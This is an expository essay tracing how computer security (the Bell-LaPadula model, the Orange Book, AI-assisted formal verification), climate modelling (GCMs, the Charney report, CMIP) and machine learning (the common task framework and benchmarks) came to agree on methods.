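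Bell and LaPadula proved that a system will always remain secure if it starts in a secure state and every operation preserves security. The proof is a simple induction, but the result gave researchers the finite task of checking the kernel's operations one by one. They developed automated theorem provers to help, and MacKenzie and Pottinger note that some of these came to count as auxiliary military equipment under export controls.

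In practice, designers had to make exceptions to the second rule. Declassifying a document means writing its contents to a lower classification level, so they exempted certain "trusted subjects" and had to justify each exemption separately. Programs can also get around the rules by communicating without writing to a file. For example, a top-secret program could fill and empty the disk in a pattern that an unclassified program could read by checking how much space was free. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe eliminating these "covert channels" as infeasible in practice.

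### The Orange Book

Schell tried to have Multics, an advanced time-sharing system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rebuilt around a kernel. According to Lipner, some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully funded the work. The project collapsed in 1976, early in the design phase. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, still supported the approach, and by the late 1970s it was helping to pay for at least four secure operating systems. Government contractors were building all of them, and nobody had yet worked out how to get the ideas into commercial products.

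Steve Walker, who had managed this research at ARPA, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and promoted a different strategy. The Pentagon would publish criteria, computer companies would build products to meet them, and the government would evaluate the results. The government set up an evaluation centre at the NSA in 1981 with Schell as deputy director. Chokhani (1992) records that the centre began evaluating products in 1982, published its criteria in 1983 and revised them in 1985 as a Defense Department standard. People called the standard the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover.

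The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) lists the standard's classes from least to most secure, starting with D, for products that failed to qualify for a higher class.

| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files |
| C2 | Users log in individually, and the system records what they do |
| B1 | The system labels files and enforces rules based on clearance |
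| B2 | A formal model covers the whole system, and designers look for covert channels |
| B3 | A small reference monitor controls all access |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a formal specification of the design and a proof that it obeys the model |

A company could reach the C classes with modest additions to an existing system. B2 required changes that would break many applications, and A1 usually required building a new system. Even at A1, the proof covered only the design. The developers had to show that their code matched the specification, but they could do this informally.

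The tiger teams had exposed a real problem, and the kernel was a serious answer to it. But the Pentagon made the design a standard before any kernel had been shown to work in wide use, and the person who had proposed the kernel helped to run the centre that graded companies' products. Companies took part mainly because they hoped to sell to the government. Outside pressure therefore did much more to settle this field than it had in molecular biology.

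### Why the programme lost its hold

Few systems reached A1. The first, in the mid-1980s, was Honeywell's SCOMP, a small communications computer that had begun as part of the Multics project. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s building a kernel for its VAX computers with A1 as the goal. The company cancelled the project in 1990, when customers were already testing the kernel, because it expected too few sales.

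Evaluation was slow and expensive for companies, as Lipner says, and each rating applied to a particular version of a product. Microsoft's Windows NT 4.0, released in 1996, received its C2 rating in December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale. Government buyers who insisted on a rating had to use old products, and many did not require one. MacKenzie and Pottinger conclude that the market undercut efforts to build highly secure systems.

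The Orange Book was written for large machines shared by people with different clearances, but computers were changing. A personal computer usually has one user, who is in more danger from programs that arrive on disks or over a network than from a colleague with a lower clearance. Windows NT 3.5 earned its C2 rating in 1995 only as a stand-alone machine without a network connection. The evaluation centre had published a companion volume on networks, the Red Book, in 1987, and by 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had their own joint criteria. The National Research Council compared these competing standards in 1991. An international standard replaced the Orange Book around the end of the 1990s.

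Some critics argued that the model was inadequate. In the mid-1980s John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, imagined a computer, System Z, that responds to any request for access by lowering every file and every user to the lowest level and then granting the request. Nobody reads up or writes down, because only one level is left. System Z therefore satisfies Bell and LaPadula's theorem while giving every user access to every file. Schneider, in *Science of Security*, summarises the fault as a failure to specify all of the system's transitions. Designers can repair it by restricting changes to levels, but the theorem does not require this.

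David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, an accountant, made a broader objection in 1987. They argued that businesses worry less about disclosure than about fraud and error. A bank wants its staff to change accounts only through approved programs that keep the books balanced, and wants different people to order goods and to pay for them. Bell and LaPadula's rules require neither. They even allow the clerk in the earlier example to overwrite the war plan, because that is writing up. Researchers had known about this gap since at least 1977, when Kenneth Biba published a model that reversed the two rules to protect data from corruption, but the Orange Book's mandatory rules still concentrated on secrecy.

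Lipner writes that the standard and its security model were eventually "largely abandoned". Some of the ideas survived. Android phones, for example, confine apps with SELinux, which NSA researchers released in 2000 and which enforces rules the apps cannot change. But the people who had built the original programme felt left behind. Schell said in 2001 that security was full of "pseudo-science and flying pigs", and veterans of Multics told younger colleagues that researchers had handled many current problems better forty years earlier. Unlike Brenner and Delbrück, who had left a field that was still using their results, Schell's group stayed in theirs as it moved on without them.

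### Did security become a science?

With no successor to the Orange Book's programme, researchers and officials began to ask whether security was a science. *Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) traces the question to the US Defense Department, which began using the phrase "science of security" around 2008. The department asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether cybersecurity could become a science. JASON replied that cybersecurity has no intrinsic laws of nature, and recommended developing a common language and basic concepts. The NSA started an annual prize for the most scientific paper on security. The government was again trying to organise the field, this time by rewarding a style of research without prescribing how systems should be designed.

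In *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity* (2011), Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, proposed looking for laws of security of the form "defences in class *D* enforce policies in class *P* despite attacks from class *A*". Such a law would still hold after particular attacks and products were forgotten.

One of his examples explains a limit of the Anderson panel's design. A reference monitor checks a single run of a program as it happens and blocks the next step if that step would break a policy. It can therefore enforce only policies that a run violates at a definite moment, which computer scientists call safety properties. For example, it can enforce "send no messages after reading file *F*" by blocking the first forbidden message. It cannot enforce "answer every request eventually", because at any moment the answer might still come. It also cannot enforce "the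 public output reveals nothing about the secret input", because checking this requires comparing runs with different secrets, and the monitor has access to only one run.

A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter safety property, but then it will block some harmless actions. The ban on writing down is one such property, and it stops the general from adding a dessert to the lunch menu. Schneider's law is a real result, and it explains why these systems block harmless actions, a problem their users had noticed long before.

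Dan Geer, a security researcher and a reviewer for the NSA's prize, used Kuhn's terms in a column for USENIX (2016), an association of computing professionals, to ask whether security is pre-paradigmatic or has a paradigm in crisis. His main candidate for a paradigm was perimeter control, in which defenders draw a boundary around a system and check the identity of everyone who crosses it. Constant connection to the internet had made the boundary hard to find. A single phone chip contained about twenty processing cores, and Geer asked whether defenders should draw it around the phone or around each core. He compared defenders' adjustments to the epicycles that astronomers added to save Ptolemy's system.

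Geer admitted that he might be wrong, and his own evidence suggests that he was. He reported that the prize's reviewers disagreed widely about what a science of security is, with some looking for a unifying theory, some for designed experiments and others for reproducible methods. Researchers in a Kuhnian crisis have at least shared a standard that is now failing them. Perimeter control, one of Geer's candidates, is closer to a common engineering assumption than to a solved problem that researchers imitate. The Bell–LaPadula model was a better candidate because it came with puzzles, methods and a standard of success, but his column does not discuss it.

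In 2017 Herley and van Oorschot argued in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that security researchers neglect lessons that other sciences learned long ago. The most important is the difference between deduction and observation. A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but only measurement can show whether those assumptions fit the world. For example, the formula for a falling body assumes no air, which is acceptable for a brick but not for a feather, and finding that out requires measuring real falls. They also wanted researchers to state what evidence would refute their claims. They found that work under the "science of security" label was no more scientific in these respects than other security research.

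Spring and colleagues replied that security is already a science. They addressed five common complaints: that experiments are impossible, that nobody can reproduce results, that there are no laws of nature, that researchers lack a common vocabulary, and that the work is "just engineering". In their view, all five depend on a picture of science that philosophers had largely given up by 1970. Scientists in many fields observe without running experiments, and they explain things by describing mechanisms more often than by citing universal laws. Spring and colleagues also considered falsifiability a poor guide because it does not help anyone design a reliable observation.

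Spring and colleagues have the stronger argument about philosophy, but it does not answer Herley and van Oorschot's complaint. A researcher can reject Popper and still ask whether anyone has measured how well a defence works. Spring and colleagues partly concede this when they propose asking instead why security's scientific process produces unsatisfactory results. Neither side claims that the field has a paradigm. Kuhn had exempted technology from his account anyway, and much of security is engineering that has to respond to new attacks.

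### Proofs become cheap

The Anderson panel's argument returned in the mid-2020s. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, published by Galois, a company that sells formal verification (the use of mathematical proof to check software), suggested that defenders might stop racing to patch flaws and instead prove that there are none. AI models had become good at finding flaws, which made the race harder to win, but they had also become good at writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that it does not matter if a model writes nonsense, because a small, trustworthy checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. There was also more code to verify. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observed that programmers no longer fully understand the code that AI agents write for them, so they need some other reason to trust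 it.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, about a project with the verification company Theorem. The project started from fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and see whether it crashes. A fuzz test that finds nothing has the same weakness as a tiger team that fails, since the next attempt might succeed. Anthropic's model Claude therefore turned existing tests into mathematical statements and proved them for all inputs up to a certain size.

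EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project covered 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude proved that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. By comparison, Anthropic notes that experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code.

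These proofs are stronger in one respect than anything A1 required, because they apply to the machine code as well as the design. But they hold only under narrow conditions. Claude's proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V processor, and Anthropic acknowledged that most people run these libraries on other kinds of chip. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announced a proof covering a complete run of a Linux program on the x86 chips common in PCs and servers. This proof was much harder to produce. One routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version. The x86 proof also still assumes one specific processor.

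In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind went beyond crashes and used AI agents to prove security properties of the unmodified code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust, including a description of how the processor behaves.

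McLean's objection applies to those trusted lines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for another verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs are easier to produce, the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. They describe an AI system that was given the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51, when the right answer is 45. The system translated the claim into formal language but made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false claim becomes provable. In another study they cite, 89.5 per cent of an agent's formal statements passed the software's checks, but only 60.5 per cent meant what they should. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say which properties someone has proved. Wayne (2026), who teaches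 the popular specification language TLA+, warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that it cannot express some of the properties users care about.

The early researchers hoped too soon that proof could replace patching. Their argument against relying on tiger teams was right, but each proof took so much expert labour that few companies could justify one. By 2026 AI had removed much of that labour. Their definition of security was a different kind of mistake. None of the 2026 projects proves anything about clearances. Anthropic took its properties from tests that programmers had already written, and DeepMind from what Signal promises its users, so in both cases the definition came from the people who make or use the software. The Orange Book took its definition from the military's rules for documents and applied it to everyone's products. A faster theorem prover in 1985 would still have passed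 System Z, so making proofs easier would not have corrected the definition.

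## Climate modelling: from models for understanding to models for prediction

Climate models are sets of equations that describe how sunlight, air, water, ice and land together produce a climate. Researchers first built them to find out how the atmosphere works, but since about 1970 have increasingly used them to project how much the planet will warm. Governments wanted those projections, as the Pentagon had wanted secure computers, but no agency graded climate models against an official design. Modelling groups instead came to work alike by running the same experiments in time for each new international report.

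### What a small model can teach

The simplest models treat the whole planet as a single point and balance the energy it absorbs against the energy it gives off. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth intercepts this light as a disc but has four times that disc's area, and it reflects about 30 per cent, so each square metre absorbs on average 1,361 × 0.7 / 4 ≈ 238 watts. A body at temperature *T* (in kelvin) radiates σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The two amounts balance when *T* ≈ 255 K, or −18°C, but the Earth's surface averages about 15°C. The greenhouse effect accounts for the 33-degree difference. Some gases absorb radiation from the ground, so most of what escapes to space comes from colder air higher up.

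Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air cuts the outgoing radiation by roughly 3.7 watts per square metre. To restore the balance, the temperature has to rise by Δ*T*₀ = 3.7 / (4σ*T*³) ≈ 1°C, if nothing else changes. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas, and warming melts ice that reflects sunlight. Suppose each degree of warming causes a further *f* degrees through such feedbacks. The total warming is Δ*T*₀(1 + *f* + *f*² + …) = Δ*T*₀ / (1 − *f*), which gives 1.5°C for *f* = 1/3, 3°C for *f* = 2/3 and 4.5°C for *f* = 7/9. Raising *f* from 2/3 to 7/9 adds as much warming as raising it from 1/3 to 2/3, although the increase in *f* is only a third as large. This explains why estimates of warming are so hard to narrow at the upper end. But this algebra cannot be used to find the value of *f*, or to predict how rain, seasons or particular regions will change.

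A one-dimensional model divides a column of air into layers and calculates how radiation and rising air carry heat between them. A general circulation model, or GCM, divides the whole atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and applies the physics of moving air to every cell, one time step after another. Clouds are much smaller than the cells, so modellers estimate their combined effect from the average conditions in each cell, using a formula called a parameterisation.

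### Experiments on imaginary planets

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried the grid method by hand during the First World War. According to a history published by the American Institute of Physics, he spent six weeks calculating eight hours of European weather and got air pressures far higher than anyone had observed. Meteorologists gave up on the method until they had electronic computers.

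In 1955 Norman Phillips, a meteorologist at Princeton, simulated a two-layer atmosphere on a computer with five kilobytes of memory. He kept the mathematics simple by putting the simulated atmosphere on a cylinder, with a grid of 17 cells by 16. The simulation produced a plausible jet stream and a realistic weather disturbance that developed for up to a month. It settled an old controversy by showing how giant eddies move energy and momentum through the atmosphere. Phillips published the work in 1956, and it became an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used it to get government funding for a long-term project, and it convinced Yale Mintz in Los Angeles that numerical models would be central to meteorology.

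Phillips belonged to a group led by Jule Charney, who favoured a hierarchy of models. *Heuristic modeling*, from Aarhus University, explains that Charney wanted simple, specialised models for testing ideas about single processes, even if they hardly resembled the real atmosphere. He treated models like laboratory apparatus. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained in 1967 that the numerical approach used in large simulations "yields little insight", because studying the computed numbers might teach no more than studying real observations.

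Syukuro Manabe, who worked on the project that grew out of Phillips's experiment, used both large and small models. In 1963 Fritz Möller had found that a simple model of the greenhouse effect was highly unstable. Manabe suspected that it left out something important. He reduced his group's GCM to a single column representing the global average, and included the heat carried upward by rising moist air, which most earlier models had omitted. In 1967 he and Richard Wetherald reported that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by roughly 2°C, the first such calculation that experts found plausible.

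They repeated the experiment with a GCM and published the result in 1975. The model planet was half damp land and half shallow swamp, with fixed clouds. It warmed by about 3.5°C, with the most warming in the Arctic. Bordoni, Kang and colleagues, in *The futures of climate modeling* (2025), stress that Manabe's group added one piece of physics at a time and so learned what each piece did. The column model alone showed that the lower atmosphere would warm while the stratosphere cooled. Adding atmospheric circulation and sea ice produced the extra Arctic warming, and later additions of land and ocean showed that land would warm faster than sea. Scientists have since observed all of these changes.

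### The turn to prediction

Manabe studied carbon dioxide because it affects the planet's heat balance. He was not worried about the future climate. In 1965, Mintz listed possible uses for his model, including long-range forecasting and deliberate climate control, but he did not mention greenhouse warming.

Heymann and Hundebøl (2017) argue in *From heuristic to predictive* that the purpose of climate modelling then changed from investigating how the climate works (heuristic modelling) to producing projections that other people can act on (predictive modelling). Aarhus University's *Predictive modeling* dates the change to around 1970 and to scientists such as William Kellogg and Stephen Schneider, who thought the prospect of people altering the climate was too important to wait for better models. In 1976 Schneider compared the models to "a very dirty crystal ball" and asked how long scientists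 should keep cleaning the glass before acting on what they saw in it. Meanwhile, environmentalism, a series of weather disasters and the energy crisis had made the public and politicians want an answer.

The Aarhus University account fits the modellers better than it fits their funders. Von Neumann had promoted weather computing in the 1940s partly because he feared that the Soviet Union might learn to use climate as a weapon. From 1970 to 1973 the US Department of Defense paid for a project on climate modification, code-named NILE BLUE, which also helped to test climate models. Funders had therefore wanted practical results from the beginning. Around 1970, some modellers adopted prediction as their own goal, and the demand for it became public. Even in this account, the two kinds of modelling overlap, because nobody can build a good predictive model without heuristic research.

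### The Charney report

By the late 1970s scientists were disagreeing in the newspapers about greenhouse warming, and the US President's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences for an assessment. Charney chaired the panel, which met in the summer of 1979. It concentrated on two GCMs, one from Manabe's group and one from James Hansen's group at NASA. Manabe's latest estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide was around 2°C, and Hansen's was 4°C.

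Both GCMs might have shared a hidden flaw, so the panel also consulted one- and two-dimensional models, which roughly agreed with them. It then settled on 3°C, plus or minus 50 per cent. In the energy-balance calculation above, this range of 1.5 to 4.5°C corresponds to *f* between 1/3 and 7/9. The members reached the range by argument and compromise, without a statistical method, but it has lasted well. In 2021 the corresponding "very likely" range was 2 to 5°C. In 2011 a group of experts credited the panel's success to its emphasis on theory and simple models. The report is the best example of Charney's hierarchy at work, because the panel took its numbers from the GCMs and relied on the simpler models for reasons to believe them.

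Stephen Schneider had recently proposed that researchers make no more than one change at a time in such comparisons, so that they could tell which change had caused a difference in the results. The intercomparison projects that came later did not follow this rule, which he called the "first law of climate modeling."

### Common experiments and common deadlines

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research. When its first report appeared in 1990, computers were still too slow to run GCMs for every emissions scenario, so the report used much simpler models for the scenarios. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) traces how GCMs took over this work.

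Atmospheric modellers began a systematic comparison of their models in 1990. Each group ran its model for the years 1979 to 1988, using the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice and the same carbon dioxide level, and submitted the results in a standard format. By 1995, 31 groups had taken part, almost the whole field. In the mid-1990s, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, extended the comparison to models that join atmosphere and ocean. It made two experiments standard, one in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year and one in which it quadruples at once.

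CMIP became more closely tied to the IPCC after new emissions scenarios were ready only a year before the 2001 report, which left most groups time to run just two of them. CMIP's organisers therefore built scenarios into its third phase and scheduled the phase to serve the 2007 report. They also opened the data to everyone. They later skipped the number four so that CMIP's phase numbers would match the IPCC's report numbers. *Climate Models* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, records growth from 18 models in the first phase to more than 100, from 49 groups, in the sixth.

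Shared protocols saved each laboratory from designing its own, and shared formats let researchers compare dozens of models with each other and with observations. But CMIP also determined much of each modelling centre's schedule, because a group that wanted to take part in a phase had to have the newest version of its GCM ready in time. The fifth phase took so much computing and staff time that it blocked other research at the centres. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues conclude that CMIP made research on GCMs more efficient, but they leave open whether concentrating on GCMs was the best way to understand the climate.

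Outside pressure explains much of how modellers used GCMs, but not why they chose them, because GCMs were already established before the IPCC existed, having solved recognised problems. When modellers redesigned CMIP for its sixth phase, they removed the emissions scenarios from the compulsory core, because a scenario mixes so many assumptions that modellers can learn little from its results about how the climate works. The scenarios remained as voluntary experiments, and the IPCC still needed them.

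Comparison also made agreement look more informative than it was. Groups volunteer their models, so nobody chose the set to cover the range of plausible climates, and many of the models share code and ideas. Averaging them can hide a result on which they agree. For example, many models predict drying in the subtropics, but at slightly different latitudes, so the dry and wet areas partly cancel in the average. Shared errors are worse, because comparing models with one another cannot reveal them. In observations, the western tropical Pacific has warmed while the eastern part has cooled slightly. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the models, on average, produce a different pattern.

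### Held's gap

The best-known criticism of this way of working came from an insider, Isaac Held, who worked at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton, where Manabe had built his models. In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), Held argued that comprehensive models were improving while the theory needed to explain their behaviour fell behind.

In Held's view, people understand a complex system by relating it to simpler ones. Biologists are lucky that evolution produced a ready-made series of these, from bacteria to fruit flies to mice, and that what they learn from one organism often applies to the next. Biologists also agreed to concentrate on a few organisms, as the phage group had done with its seven viruses. Climate scientists have to invent their simpler systems and then persuade colleagues to spend years on them. Held chose Phillips's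 two-layer model of 1956 as the *E. coli* of climate models.

He also argued, on practical grounds, that modellers need to understand the whole model because they cannot test every component separately. They can check a model's formula for how clear air absorbs radiation against detailed calculations and laboratory measurements. They have no such check for convection, the rising of warm, moist air that forms storms, so they have to tinker with how the model represents it. Many models, for instance, produce two bands of tropical rain in the eastern Pacific where there should be only one. Modellers who know which feature of the convection formula exaggerates the second band can correct it instead of trying changes more or less at random.

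Held wanted intermediate models to connect simple models with comprehensive ones. One he described has moist air on a rotating sphere with a uniform surface and no clouds. Changing its convection formula markedly changed the tropical rain bands, and the model was simple enough that researchers had a fair chance of finding out why. He blamed theorists, himself included, for building too many such models, each too elaborate for anyone else to want to adopt. He asked for fewer, more elegant ones that many people would study. He also suggested increasing the number of comprehensive models, since each reflects only one possible set of modelling choices.

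Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues later found signs that the gap had persisted. They collected 280 papers from six journals that used results from CMIP's fifth phase. Of these, 98 tried to interpret what the models did, but none examined the parameterisations behind the results. Before CMIP, the people who analysed a GCM had usually helped to build it, but now most had not and treated it as a black box. The sample exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it excluded papers on only one or two models. Those papers are the most likely to examine a model's inner workings, and the article cites several that do.

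### Tracing errors

The first intercomparison was supposed to measure the differences between models and explain them. It produced 26 diagnostic subprojects, but many errors remained unexplained. In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that this was unavoidable. The parts of a GCM interact as it runs, programmers patch each part to fit the existing code, and later parts come to depend on the patches. Nobody can then tell how much each part contributes to a failure.

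O'Loughlin, in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (2023), replies that scientists do trace errors, especially within one model. When new emissions data made an American model too warm, its developers ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to the way it forms clouds around airborne particles. O'Loughlin places more of the blame on comparisons between models, because dozens of models differ in many ways at once, contrary to Stephen Schneider's law, and nobody can rerun all of them hundreds of times. The people who know how each model works are also scattered. Each group tunes its model by adjusting uncertain numbers until the results match observations, and knowledge of what it adjusted mostly stays within the group. Tuning can hide one error behind another. For example, modellers can correct the planet's energy balance by changing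 how fast ice crystals fall.

Some diagnoses have succeeded even across many models. In 1995 Peter Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry in each of 15 atmospheric models. In some models the heat flowed north across much of the southern hemisphere, the wrong direction. They suspected the clouds, and when they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with the observed effect, the error disappeared. This identified the kind of process at fault, though not the faulty formula in any particular model. A 2014 comparison of only four models was more specific, tracing one model's unusually large cooling of the polar stratosphere to chemical reactions that the model left out.

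O'Loughlin therefore suggests comparing three or four models at a time with their developers present, and keeping a shared record of past errors and how people found them. The successful cases refute the claim that diagnosis is impossible, but because O'Loughlin picked them as successes, they don't show how often it works. One drawback of small comparisons, which O'Loughlin admits, is that a few models cover even less of the range of possible climates than CMIP does.

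### What the large models made possible

Defenders of comprehensive models can point to questions that no simple model could have answered. Physicists might have guessed that a warmer world would have more evaporation and rain, but soil, clouds and winds interact in so many ways that the guess could have been wrong. Manabe and Wetherald needed a GCM to show that these effects occurred together, with soils drying in one region while rain increased in another. From 2001 the IPCC also used comprehensive models to separate human from natural influences on twentieth-century climate. Held accepted that simulations of global warming could not wait until computers were fast enough for more detailed models. Open data also let researchers without a supercomputer test their ideas on other people's simulations.

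Simple models also remained in use. In 1986, Mark Cane and Stephen Zebiak used their reduced model of the tropical Pacific to make the first successful forecast of an El Niño, the periodic warming of that ocean. Bordoni and colleagues report that the US weather agency still includes the model among its forecasts and that it remains competitive with far more complex ones. Other simple models serve as emulators. Researchers tune them to reproduce the output of comprehensive models and can run them on a laptop. The IPCC uses emulators to pass results from its physical scientists to its other working groups.

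Held wanted simple models that explain the large ones, and the emulators only partly meet that need. An emulator is mainly meant to reproduce a large model's results with less computation, and it can do so without showing why the large model behaves as it does. The El Niño model is closer to what Held wanted, because its builders began with a theory of how the ocean and atmosphere interact.

### A seventh phase, and models that learn

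By the mid-2020s, CMIP's own organisers were saying that the workload had grown too heavy. For the sixth phase, 22 separate projects asked modelling centres for simulations, and the centres hurried to finish them in time for the IPCC. Dunne and colleagues add that the centres bear most of the cost while the people who analyse the results get the credit. In *A Perspective on the Future of CMIP*, Stevens (2024) wrote that serving the IPCC had become CMIP's "animating force". The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's article on this commentary, *Coordinating climate modeling to stimulate climate science*, puts the effort at an estimated $3 billion.

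The seventh phase slightly enlarges the set of compulsory experiments and makes the rest optional, including the Assessment Fast Track, a short list intended for the next IPCC report. Centres may still feel obliged to take part. In the CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024), 27 of 28 groups said they planned to contribute by the end of 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, more than 30 centres are expected to supply over five million gigabytes of data.

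Hewitt, Flato and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data*, propose separating research from routine production more thoroughly. Simulations of the recent past would come out every year and projections every five years. A semi-operational service would eventually produce both, while CMIP would continue to do the research. Dedicated staff would take over much of the work of running simulations, which would leave modellers more time for exploration. But the service would need steady funding, which it does not yet have.

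Machine learning may change the work more than any new schedule. Bordoni and colleagues note that weather models trained on data now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts, and that a graduate student can run one on a laptop. These models still learn from data that physics-based models helped to produce. For climate, researchers are putting learned parameterisations inside conventional GCMs. These can make a simulation unstable, be hard to interpret physically, or fail in a climate unlike the one they were trained on. The last problem is hard to test for, because nobody can check a projection for 2080 within days, as forecasters can with the weather. Bordoni and colleagues therefore want theory and simple models to remain part of the work.

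## Machine learning: agreement built on benchmarks

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that people wrote for them. From the late 1980s, machine learning researchers increasingly judged methods by their scores on shared data, which let them agree about what worked while they still disagreed about why. Climate modellers also compared their models through common experiments, but they had no single number for deciding which was best. After 2012 most machine learning researchers also converged on one method, deep learning, which uses neural networks. These are layers of simple connected units that adjust their connections during training.

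### Rival schools and patient money

AI began with several schools, which *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs to imitate how people solve problems. John McCarthy favoured formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who worked separately, built early neural networks. These researchers could not settle their differences by asking whose programs most resembled the mind, because nobody understood the mind well enough to judge.

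ARPA, their main patron, did not press them to settle anything. The Pentagon agency, which also paid for secure operating systems, gave large grants to a few leading laboratories and asked for little in return. One veteran interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) called this "patient money". Researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as moving imaginary blocks, and audiences judged the results by how impressed they were. Programs that solved toy problems seldom solved larger ones, because the number of possibilities grows explosively with the size of the problem. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, which apply rules supplied by human specialists. When these systems disappointed buyers, both the investment and the easy grants dried up.

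Speech recognition had lost its reputation earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. By the mid-1980s ARPA, now called DARPA, wanted to fund speech recognition research again and needed a way to show what the funding achieved.

### The common task

Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a competition in 1985. His colleague Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, organised the first one in 1987. The method, which became known as the common task framework, or benchmarking, has four steps.

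1. The funder chooses a task, such as transcribing speech, and a score, such as the share of words a program gets right.
2. Every team receives the same training examples, with the correct answers.
3. A neutral body holds back other examples as a test set. For DARPA this was the government's standards institute, now called NIST.
4. That body scores every program on the test set and ranks them, and the teams explain their methods to one another.

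A program's accuracy on a test set of *n* examples is *A* = (number of correct answers) / *n*. The test examples have to be new to the program, because a program that had only memorised the training examples would score perfectly on those. Accuracy has a sampling error of roughly √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*). For a program that gets 90 per cent of 1,000 examples right, this is about one percentage point, so a lead of a few examples may be luck.

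Researchers had discovered the value of shared data before. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits in the early 1960s. Until then, laboratories had tested their character-reading methods only on their own samples. One method's accuracy fell from the 78.4 per cent its inventors had reported to 19.6 per cent on the shared characters. Bledsoe, one of the inventors, later trained a program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten. This was probably the first recorded split between training and test data.

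In DARPA's 1987 contest, a team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses recordings to estimate the probability of different sequences of sounds and words. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams competing, it won decisively.

Researchers had complained that the tests were like being back in first grade. They accepted the tests partly because money was scarce. Church and Hestness (2019) argue in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other kind of programme could have obtained American funding at the time. But researchers were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some laboratories joined the contests without any DARPA money. The linguist Mark Liberman compared the cycle of training and testing to an addictive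 gambling game.

### Agreeing about progress without agreeing about theory

Researchers who disagree about theory can still compare results on a benchmark, as long as they agree that the task matters and that the test is fair. A logician and a statistician may have incompatible ideas of intelligence, but both can count the words that a speech recognition program transcribes wrongly. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, argues that benchmarks "pacify" conflicts by setting theoretical disputes aside, and compares the resulting work to the puzzle-solving of Kuhn's normal science. He adds that the scores don't show why researchers chose a particular benchmark. A linguist who wants to know how people understand speech may learn nothing from a ranking of transcription programs.

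The phage group had done something similar when it agreed to study the same seven viruses and left the theory of the gene open. The Orange Book also came from the Pentagon, but it prescribed a design, so a product without a reference monitor could not reach the top classes however well it resisted attack. DARPA set a task and let any design compete, so a method that funders and most researchers had underrated could still win.

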